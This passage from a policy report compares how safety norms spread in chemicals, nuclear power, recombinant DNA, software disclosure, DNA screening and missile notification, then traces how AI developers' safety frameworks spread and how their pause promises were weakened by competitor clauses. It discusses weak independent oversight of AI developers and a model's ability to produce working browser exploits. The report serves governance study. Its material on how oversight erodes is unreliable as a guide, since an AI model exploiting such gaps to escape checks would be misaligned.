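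King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, could improve its members' environmental performance without formal sanctions. They used the toxic emissions data that American factories must report to the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit that year. Facilities that emitted more than this scored poorly. King and Lenox averaged the scores for each firm and compared how fast members and non-members improved.

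Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and they tended to pollute more for their size and line of business. After 1990 they improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox suggest that membership helped hide poor performance, because a poor performer could point to the code and look much like a good one.

The evidence that members did worse is weaker than the evidence that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. The improvement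 sped up after the programme began, but only among non-members, so the programme might have helped by turning public attention to the companies outside it.

The industry replied that the programme had changed. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes a statement that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a mandatory security programme. Basta later praised the addition of compulsory compliance and audits in the trade magazine *Chemical Processing*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal report that credits the study with a direct role in the reform. These replies are consistent with the original finding, which covers the years before the audits, and if anything support it, since the industry added the outside checks that King and Lenox had found missing.

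The oil spill commission, however, credits Responsible Care's success mainly to informal pressure, such as executives confronting their peers at meetings. The association already held such meetings in the period King and Lenox studied, but they found no benefit to members. Drawing on Rees, they contrast the programme with INPO: the nuclear industry had fewer companies, regulation limited competition among them, and the NRC could punish those that INPO could not persuade.

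### Recombinant DNA, from moratorium to guidelines

Molecular biologists agreed on a rule before any accident happened. In June 1973, scientists at a conference in New Hampshire worried that splicing genes from different species might turn harmless bacteria into dangerous ones, and asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into it. On 26 July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments. Many scientists protested, but all observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

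About 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that recombinant DNA research could continue under strict conditions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, turned those conditions into guidelines and released them on 23 June 1976. The guidelines were unusually specific. For each type of experiment, they required a level of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers on exit, and a level of biological containment. At the middle level of biological containment, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

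The guidelines bound only laboratories that NIH ran or funded, but NIH (1976) expected others to adopt them, and other federal agencies soon did. Accounts differ on private companies. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson 1982), written for Congress, says that most of industry complied voluntarily. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that federal agencies made the few private laboratories then using the technique follow the guidelines. Congress passed none of the twelve bills it considered between 1976 and 1979, but even companies that complied voluntarily could see that a law was possible.

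NIH then eased the rules from January 1979, lowered containment requirements twice in 1980, and in July 1981 exempted work with the strain of bacteria that about 80% of studies used. Commercial pressure had been building. Stanford had filed for a patent on the basic technique in 1974, and Genentech, the first company built on it, was founded in 1976. But researchers could also point to years of experiments without harm. NIH published proposed changes in advance and debated them in open meetings, so outsiders could judge the reasons. After two prominent scientists proposed a voluntary code, NIH's advisory committee voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep the guidelines mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

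A rule that loosens in this way has not necessarily failed. The biologists had started with more caution than they expected to need and had built in a procedure for correcting it.

### Software flaws and fixed deadlines

The norm for disclosing software flaws took far longer. If someone who finds a flaw tells only the software's maker, the maker may ignore it, but publishing the flaw also informs attackers. CERT/CC, a centre for coordinating such reports, opened in November 1988 after the Morris worm spread across the early internet. By November 1993 researchers were posting to Bugtraq, a public mailing list on security flaws, according to disclose.io's *a sourced history of the terms*.

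The two sides argued for years about how long a maker should have to respond to a reported flaw. According to Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure*, a researcher posted RFPolicy to Bugtraq in 2000, giving makers five working days to reply to a report. CERT/CC settled on 45 days before publication, which it considered a tough deadline for a large organization. After almost a decade of debate, Schepherd (2003) still found no accepted standard. The International Organization for Standardization published one, ISO/IEC 29147, in 2014.

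That year Google started Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software and gives the maker 90 days to fix them before making them public. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Microsoft's software two days before Microsoft was due to fix it, and soon afterwards did the same to Apple, as eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* reported. Google kept the deadline, and a month later Google (2015) applied it to all its staff and called 90 days a middle course.

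The person who finds a flaw can enforce this norm alone. A software maker does not have to join anything or agree to the deadline, so a new company is subject to it from the day it releases a product. Fixed deadlines are now common practice, but their length still varies, and Google keeps adjusting its own. Under the current policy of Project Zero (2019), a maker that meets the 90-day deadline gets another 30 days after the fix before the details become public.

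### Gene-synthesis firms and their customers

Firms that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply someone with the genes of a dangerous virus. In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended that they all screen orders in the same way. Two groups of companies published rival codes in November 2009, sixteen days apart. The group that lasted, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, had five members with about 80% of the world's capacity, according to its founding announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. Its members agreed to check each customer and the sequence ordered. The US government issued its own recommendations in 2010.

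By 2022 the consortium had 23 members. To join, a firm must show that it can screen orders, but the consortium does not test it again, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). A member could therefore let its screening slip without anyone noticing, and a firm that dislikes screening can stay out.

Competition also discourages screening. JCVI, a genomics research institute, expected screening to burden American firms more as DNA prices fell and foreign rivals, which might not screen, competed for the same customers. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025) reports that firms in many parts of the world can deliver short pieces of DNA within 24 hours, so even a brief manual check causes a noticeable delay. Benchtop machines that let customers make their own DNA may eventually take some orders away from the screening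 firms.

### Missile launches

A missile test can look like an attack, so in 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other of launches that would leave their own territory in the other's direction. A 1988 agreement extended this to all launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and required at least 24 hours' notice of the date, launch area and target area. This fuller rule came 31 years after the Soviet Union first tested an intercontinental missile in 1957.

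The launch notification agreement has survived very bad relations between the United States and Russia. When Russia suspended the last nuclear arms treaty between the two countries in 2023, it said it would keep sending launch notices. In 2002, 93 states signed the Hague Code, a wider code of conduct that includes such notices. China has not joined, but it warned the United States before a missile test over the Pacific in September 2024.

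A state that announces a missile test protects itself, because the other side is less likely to mistake the test for a first strike. An AI developer that tells a rival about a coming release gains much less and may give away its plans. Warnings about a dangerous flaw shared by several developers' models would be closer to missile test announcements, since each developer would want to receive them.

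### From trigger to common practice

Each count in the table starts from the event that first alarmed that group. Software had no single such event, so its count starts with the public mailing list.

| Practice | Trigger | First common rule | Time to the rule | Near-universal practice | Further time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer inspection of US nuclear plants | Accident, March 1979 | INPO, December 1979 | 9 months | All operators joined at the start | None |
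| Responsible Care in the US | Bhopal, December 1984 | October 1989 | 4 years 10 months | About 160 of 1,500 firms studied had joined by 1996 | Not reached by 1996 |
| Recombinant DNA: moratorium | Conference, June 1973 | July 1974 | 13 months | Observed at once | None |
| Recombinant DNA: guidelines | Conference, June 1973 | June 1976 | 3 years | Most of industry by 1982 | At most 6 years |
| Disclosure of software flaws | Public mailing list, by November 1993 | ISO standard, 2014 | About 20 years | Deadlines common, but of different lengths | Not reached for a single deadline |
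| Screening of DNA orders | Official advice, December 2006 | November 2009 | 2 years 11 months | Firms with about 80% of capacity at the start | Full coverage not shown |
| Notice of missile launches | First long-range test, August 1957 | 1971, in full 1988 | 14 and 31 years | China outside the 2002 code | Not reached |

Several entries depend on the choice of dates. Counting from Berg's letter instead of the 1973 conference would cut the wait for the guidelines to 23 months, and counting from the Morris worm would add five years to the software case. The share of firms understates Responsible Care's reach, because the association's members made most of the industry's output.

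The norms that became nearly universal did so within a few years. The others spread to the firms that were willing to join and then largely stalled. In both successful cases, institutions controlled something that nearly everyone needed. NIH had research money, and the NRC and the insurer could make it very hard to run a reactor. With so few cases, the pattern could be a coincidence. The sample is also biased towards success, since an industry that never agreed on a rule would not be in the table.

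AI developers reached a first agreement, the Seoul commitments, about as quickly as the nuclear industry reached its own. But every nuclear operator joined INPO, and several of the companies that signed in Seoul still had no published framework more than a year later.

### How far the comparison holds

The frontier group has about fifteen members, fewer than INPO's 27 in 2007 and far fewer than the American chemical industry, so each developer can watch all the others. A serious accident at one could bring restrictions on the rest, as the utilities feared after Three Mile Island. However, AI developers compete directly for customers, so an accident that hurts one may send business to another. INPO says its members kept sharing safety information even after deregulation made some of them competitors, but by then they had been sharing it for more than a decade and the insurer was still checking.

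AI developers lack the nuclear industry's stable technology. The oil spill commission noted that nuclear utilities ran a small number of known designs at fixed sites, so inspectors could compare plants and reuse what they had learned. It thought the nuclear model would need changes even for offshore drilling, where companies keep moving to new sites and bringing in new equipment. Frontier AI systems change even faster. The recombinant DNA guidelines are a better guide, because NIH could revise them several times in six years without reopening the question of whether to have guidelines at all.

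Entry also differs. Building a frontier model is expensive, but newcomers still do it. xAI, founded in 2023, released Grok 4 in 2025. In this respect AI is more like gene synthesis, where new firms can undercut careful ones and customers can turn to a supplier abroad. Open-weight models are AI's counterpart to bench-top DNA machines.

The largest gap is that frontier AI has no licensing authority. A utility cannot run a reactor without the NRC's permission, and a biologist in the 1970s could do little without NIH funding. No single body has comparable power over all frontier developers, and those in the United States and China answer to different governments. The planned AI standards body modelled on FINRA, the self-regulator of American brokers, would need backing from an authority with that kind of power to work as INPO does. Without it, the body would be closer to Responsible Care before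 audits were introduced.

Outsiders would also find it harder to tell whether an AI scheme was working. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required both members and non-members to report their emissions every year, in the same units. AI developers choose most of the tests in their system cards and run many of them themselves.

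## How did published safety frameworks spread, and why were their promises weakened?

OpenAI tried to start a norm of cautious release four years before any AI developer published a safety framework. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. In May it switched to a staged release of larger and larger versions, which ended with the full model in November. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the staged release a prototype for responsible norms.

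Other developers did not adopt staged release. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts that by November the feared harms had not appeared and alternatives to GPT-2 were already available. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that staging did little good because others could easily replicate the work, though it might set a precedent. A developer that withholds a model its rivals can copy bears the whole burden of the delay and prevents very little harm. Over the next few years, developers settled on testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it.

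A developer again withheld a model from the public in 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, for finding and fixing security flaws. Anthropic had much better evidence of danger than OpenAI had for GPT-2 in 2019. On a test that used flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced two working attacks in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. One reason GPT-2's example failed to set a norm may be that its danger was still hypothetical.

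### From one framework to twelve

The White House brought several developers together for the first time in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. The July 2023 promises covered only models more powerful than any released by then. In September the White House changed the wording to cover models more powerful than the company's own best. Under the earlier wording, a company that stayed slightly behind the frontier might never have built a model that its promises covered.

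On 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first policy linking specific capabilities to specific safeguards, which it called a Responsible Scaling Policy. It used an idea that METR had introduced that year. Anthropic hoped that rivals would copy the policy and compete to have better safeguards. Anthropic (2026) counts this as a success because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

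In May 2024, sixteen companies at the AI summit in Seoul agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined them later. METR covered three frameworks in its first comparison, in August 2024, and twelve in December 2025. All twelve publishers were among the twenty signatories, so frameworks had not spread beyond the companies that signed. The pledge may have persuaded them to publish, or the companies willing to publish may have been the ones willing to sign.

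Of the eight signatories that METR did not count among the twelve with frameworks in late 2025, its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The other two were IBM, which had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not signatories and had published no framework either.

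The latest count is also twelve, according to Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organization GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (last updated March 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, found no published framework at Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek or Zhipu, and urged Mistral to publish a full one.

| Date | Event | Companies |
|---|---|---|
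| February to November 2019 | OpenAI withholds GPT-2, then releases it in stages | 1 |
| July 2023 | First signing of the White House commitments | 7 |
| September 2023 | Second signing of the White House commitments | 15 in total |
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes the first safety framework | 1 |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | 16, later 20 |
| July 2024 | Apple signs the White House commitments | 16 in total |
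| August 2024 | METR's first comparison of frameworks | 3 |
| December 2025 | METR's later count of frameworks | 12 |
| March 2026 | Williams and Freund's count of frameworks | 12 |

Future counts of published frameworks will be harder to interpret because some laws now require them. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI has written a Frontier Governance Framework for specific regulatory obligations.

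### How the promises scored

Two studies have scored what companies did after they signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They then looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the sixteen companies had met each indicator. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

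The companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Those that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish their evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect the gap arose because the commitments suited the early signatories' business better.

Inflection's score is a reason to doubt that signing early itself led to higher scores. The company signed in July 2023 and scored 36.7%, below the average of the September group. The top six places went to the other six July signatories, which are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. The White House had started with leading developers, which had more to report and more staff to report it. The study can't separate these advantages from the effect of signing early or belonging to the association.

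The scores also measure disclosure more than conduct, since a company that kept a promise privately got no credit for it. On protecting model weights, the average score was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. Some of those eleven mostly do not build models, and others may have good reason to keep their security arrangements private. Commercial motives also affect disclosure. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which helps sell the models, but even OpenAI failed the indicator on reporting limitations.

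*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper from SaferAI, scored the twelve published frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026. It gave each framework between 0 and 100% on each of 65 weighted criteria, which were based on risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs its own decisions. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

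Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. These low scores mean little by themselves, because the researchers deliberately chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company that came third with 24%.

Companies evidently copied the idea of a safety framework without copying the best parts of one another's. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median is 20%. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, while the median company scored zero.

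The 54% is probably somewhat too high. Taking the highest of twelve scores on each criterion favors overly generous scores as well as good practices, and a practice that suits one company may not suit another. But these problems are unlikely to explain a threefold gap.

The SaferAI researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them. An outsider cannot tell whether xAI dropped the thresholds because they were flawed or only because they were inconvenient.

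### What companies promised about pausing

The most demanding promise in a framework is to halt a model's release or development. In December 2025, METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 had both, and only Cohere's had neither.

Anthropic's promise is the easiest to trace because the company keeps old versions online with a log of changes. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written soon after the first framework, committed the company to pausing the scaling of its models, or delaying their release, whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company wrote that if a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, and that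 security was not ready, "we will pause training" until it was. The company would delete the weights of an existing model if it could not protect them even with interim measures, though it expected this to be necessary very rarely.

The framework did change what Anthropic did. In May 2025 the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of model weights. It says the framework led it to build better filters. In the same month, however, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, saying that the dangers in question did not require protection against them.

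Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic still promised to keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals did. It moved stronger measures, such as security that could stop state-backed thieves, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. In place of the old promise, it promised to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models and a list of safety goals against which it would grade itself.

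Anthropic has since revised the new version four times. In April 2026 it added a statement that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, so rivals and customers cannot learn from the statement when Anthropic would pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still contains no general promise to pause.

| Framework | Rule on stopping | Exception or later change |
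|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Pause training if the required security is not in place | May lower its requirements if another developer crosses a threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| Anthropic, versions 3.0 to 3.4 (2026) | Delay if it has a clear lead, or if all comparable competitors have strong safeguards | No general promise in other cases |
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | No release at the "High" level, and safeguards during development at "Critical", until it has sufficiently minimized the risks | May adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
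| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Conditions for halting both release and development | Future of Life Institute urged it in 2026 to reverse its "backsliding" on pausing |
| Meta, as of December 2025 | Stop development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Meta had weakened or dropped its promise |

Meta's rule in this table is about as firm as Anthropic's old one. It is harder to tell how firm Google DeepMind's is. SaferAI researchers marked the company down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", and the Future of Life Institute could not determine which body inside the company could halt a release without the agreement of its top executives.

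### How a competitor-contingent clause works

A competitor-contingent clause lets a company relax its own rule if rivals do not follow a similar one. Anthropic had such a clause from the start. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the clause so that it could lower its requirements if any other developer crossed, or was about to cross, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The clause was in a footnote, and many readers thought the promise to pause was unconditional.

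In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and it must say publicly that it is making an adjustment. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. Requiring a public statement is useful because it gives other developers and the press a chance to object.

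Both clauses make a norm fragile when newcomers arrive. In the critical-share model, a company follows a practice as long as enough others do, but under these clauses one careless developer could be enough to release a company from its rule, even if every other developer is careful. The clauses don't require a company to relax its rule, but if one established developer uses its clause, its rivals can point to a second example when they consider using theirs.

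In 2026 Anthropic reversed the direction of its clause on other developers' safeguards. Suppose two developers begin with strict safeguards, and each may relax them if the other does. Both stay strict until one relaxes. Now suppose both begin with weaker safeguards, and each promises to strengthen them once the other has. Neither has to go first, so both can keep their promises indefinitely without strengthening anything. The direction of the clause determines whether the developers start out strict or lax, but they can end up both strict or both lax under either version, and each outcome sustains itself once they reach it.

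Anthropic's current policy has two main commitments to delay that depend on its competitors. Both concern "highly capable" models, which could replace or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Under a third commitment, if a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar expense, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay anything.

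The commitment about having a lead partly solves the problem of who goes first, because a leader has less to lose by waiting. It does not help in a close race, where much depends on what Anthropic knows about its rivals' safeguards. If Anthropic knew nothing about them, the old clause left its own strict rule in place, whereas under the new clause the commitment to match them does not apply. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

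The condition becomes harder to meet as more competitors develop highly capable models, because Anthropic would have to confirm strong safeguards at each one. Suppose, for illustration, that it had a 90% chance of doing so at each rival, independently of the others. Its chance of confirming them at every rival would be 81% with two rivals, 66% with four and 23% with fourteen. The real chances would not be independent, since companies watch one another, and few companies may have highly capable models at first.

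### Realism or moved goalposts

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one careful company paused while others continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. One of its executives told *TIME*, in a remark quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

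Anthropic gives two further reasons. The first is that its thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had come out. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the ambiguous results persuaded few of them. The second reason is that it doubted it could meet the strictest standards alone. The research organization RAND had concluded in a report that security against the most capable state attackers was not currently possible.

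Williams and Freund also argue that a strict rule could make a company's risk assessments less reliable, because the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means a very expensive delay. Anthropic could have kept the promise and used its escape clause later, but then it would have had a reason to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, whether or not this was true. Williams and Freund prefer an openly weaker promise to either a strict rule or the escape clause. They reacted badly to the new version at first but became more positive after studying the risk reports and safety goals.

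The Future of Life Institute's seven outside reviewers called the retreat by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta from their promises a "moving goalpost" and argued that it had undermined safety frameworks across the board, although they still graded Anthropic's framework the best among the nine companies they assessed. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns, so their judgment that the frameworks were undermined deserves some caution. There is less reason to doubt that the promises changed, which anyone can check in Anthropic's case by comparing versions of its framework.

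Even thezvi, a sympathetic reader, described Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* as basically giving up on hard commitments, though he credited it for admitting this openly before it broke them.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether rivals respond to a company's example. Anthropic argued for dropping the promise on the assumption that rivals would go on more or less as before whether or not it paused. But its original case for having a framework was that rivals would copy it, and it says they did. If rivals copy strict promises, they may also copy weak ones, and Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their promises without adding anything in return. Anthropic could reply that publishing a similar document is much easier than pausing, so the fact that rivals copied its framework is no evidence that they would also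 copy a pause. That reply is fair, but it also means that the spread of frameworks between 2023 and 2025 was weaker evidence of a norm than it looked.

Anthropic broadened its clause in October 2024, OpenAI added one in April 2025, and Anthropic dropped its general promise in February 2026. This sequence does not show whether the companies copied one another or each responded separately to the same competition.

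Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept its old promise, because it withdrew the promise before keeping it became difficult. In explaining the new policy, the company says it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it pauses while less careful rivals continue. Williams and Freund had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but they still see a loss. Breaking a clear promise would have brought heavy public criticism and perhaps action by regulators, whereas a report that admits to high risk and explains why the company is going ahead will probably draw a weaker reaction.

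In 2026, AI companies applied the same reasoning to an industry-wide pause. Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each offer depends on several well-funded companies in both the United States and China stopping at the same time, on the same verifiable terms. No company offered to go first, and none defined what would start or end the pause. These conditions are reasonable for a company that fears being overtaken, but if every company sets them, no pause will happen until someone organizes an agreement.

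### The normalization of deviance

Besides competition, gradual drift may help explain why developers weakened their promises. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations can drift into danger without anyone deciding to accept more risk. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had seen erosion in the rocket boosters' seals on earlier flights, but it looked more acceptable each time a shuttle returned safely. By the night before the launch, the engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that flying was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

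The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Barkett and colleagues identify four mechanisms behind it and find each of them in AI development:

- *Production pressure.* Competition makes safety work look like an obstacle to release.
- *False assurance from past success.* Each model that a company releases without disaster makes the next release easier to approve.
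- *Structural secrecy.* Safety teams, product teams and executives work separately, so a warning may not reach the people who decide.
- *Erosion of independent oversight.* Developers write the frameworks, run most of the tests and judge the results themselves.

They compare the last of these to the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, for which Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

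Barkett and colleagues' account is conceptual. They do not measure drift at any AI company, and they say the available evidence, including the revisions to safety frameworks, fits honest learning as well as it fits normalization. They also chose three cases that had ended in disaster, which can show how drift works but not how often it ends badly.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell drift from learning, but leave the test to future research. A company that is learning should change its rules after new information about safety, making its thresholds better qualified or stronger, while one that is drifting should change them after competitive events, with more permissive wording and more firmly established competitor clauses. Anthropic's record gives some idea of how the test might come out.

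Anthropic's record is mixed. Anthropic (2026) reports in its version history that, during the framework's first year, it finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. Loosening a rule soon after breaking it fits normalization, but Anthropic's stated reason, that hurried testing had been poor, fits learning. The February 2026 rewrite cites competitors, so it fits drift better. Some later revisions were stricter, such as a July 2026 requirement to disclose when the company has cut material from a public risk report. A company's stated reasons are also weak evidence, since it would probably offer a safety reason either way.

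The theory fits the biggest change least well. Vaughan's engineers and managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe and did not notice how far their standards had moved. Anthropic announced its change, explained it and published the old text beside the new. That looks much more like the deliberate response to rivals that the coordination model describes. Normalization may better explain small revisions that attract no attention, which few outsiders could find at companies that publish no change log.

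### Frameworks against the four checks

No framework norm passes all four checks for a settled norm, but publishing a framework comes much closer than pausing does.

Publishing a safety framework is common enough to count as a norm among the leading American developers, but not across the frontier group as a whole, because the Chinese companies and Mistral have not published one. Fewer companies promised to pause than published frameworks, and four of the six that had promised to halt both release and development have since weakened or dropped their pledges.

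Some parts of the frameworks are more specific than others. An outsider can easily check whether a company has published a framework, and Anthropic also promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its main procedures. The thresholds are much harder to check. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026 and admits that it has been hard to define.

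Companies have kept some rules when doing so was moderately burdensome. Anthropic built its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI delayed parts of its Astra release by several weeks. No company has shown that it would keep a rule that let a rival overtake it, and companies have included clauses that make their commitments depend on what competitors do, so that they do not have to. The norm of publishing a framework has hardly been tested, because a company can keep publishing one while weakening its contents.

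The clearest failure so far is among newcomers. Zhipu, Mistral and, some time after the summit, MiniMax signed the Seoul commitments, but none had published a safety framework by the end of 2025. xAI did publish one, but the final version came out fifteen months after the summit and omitted the thresholds that were in the draft.

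## Do new entrants take up the practices of established developers?

New entrants can also adopt or ignore practices other than safety frameworks. The broadest comparison of these practices is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which scores companies on matters from dangerous-capability tests to whistleblower protection. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and each company's overall score is the average of its domain scores. The edition gives OpenAI a C in one place and a C+ in another, so the numerical scores are safer to use than the letter grades.

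The table shows the new scores beside those the Future of Life Institute published in December 2025. The EU code is a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show they comply with the European Union's AI Act.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Public framework | Seoul commitments | EU code | Answered 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Yes | Signed | Signed | Yes |
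| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Yes | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Yes | Signed | Signed | Yes |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | Yes | Signed | Declined | Yes |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 1.12 | 0.88 | No | Signed | No public stance | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | No | Not signed | No public stance | No |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | Yes | Signed | Safety chapter only | No |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | No | Not signed | No public stance | No |
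| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | No | Signed | Signed | No |

All six entrants scored well below the three established developers. Google DeepMind, the lowest of the three, scored 0.69 points above Meta, and Meta scored 0.99 points above Mistral.

These scores measure what companies disclose at least as much as what they do. The institute relies on public documents and its own survey, and it concedes that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Reviewers could weigh the indicators within a domain as they saw fit, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how far they disagreed. The institute's choice of indicators also reflects its campaigning. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company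 answered the institute's survey. A company could match its rivals' safety practices and still do badly on both.

The index also leaves out six of the fifteen frontier developers: Amazon, Baidu, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Thinking Machines Lab. The institute chose companies mainly by their place in an April 2026 ranking from Arena, and wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

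### Meta and xAI change places

In the winter edition, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth, only 0.07 points apart. By the summer, Meta ranked fourth and xAI seventh, with half of Meta's score.

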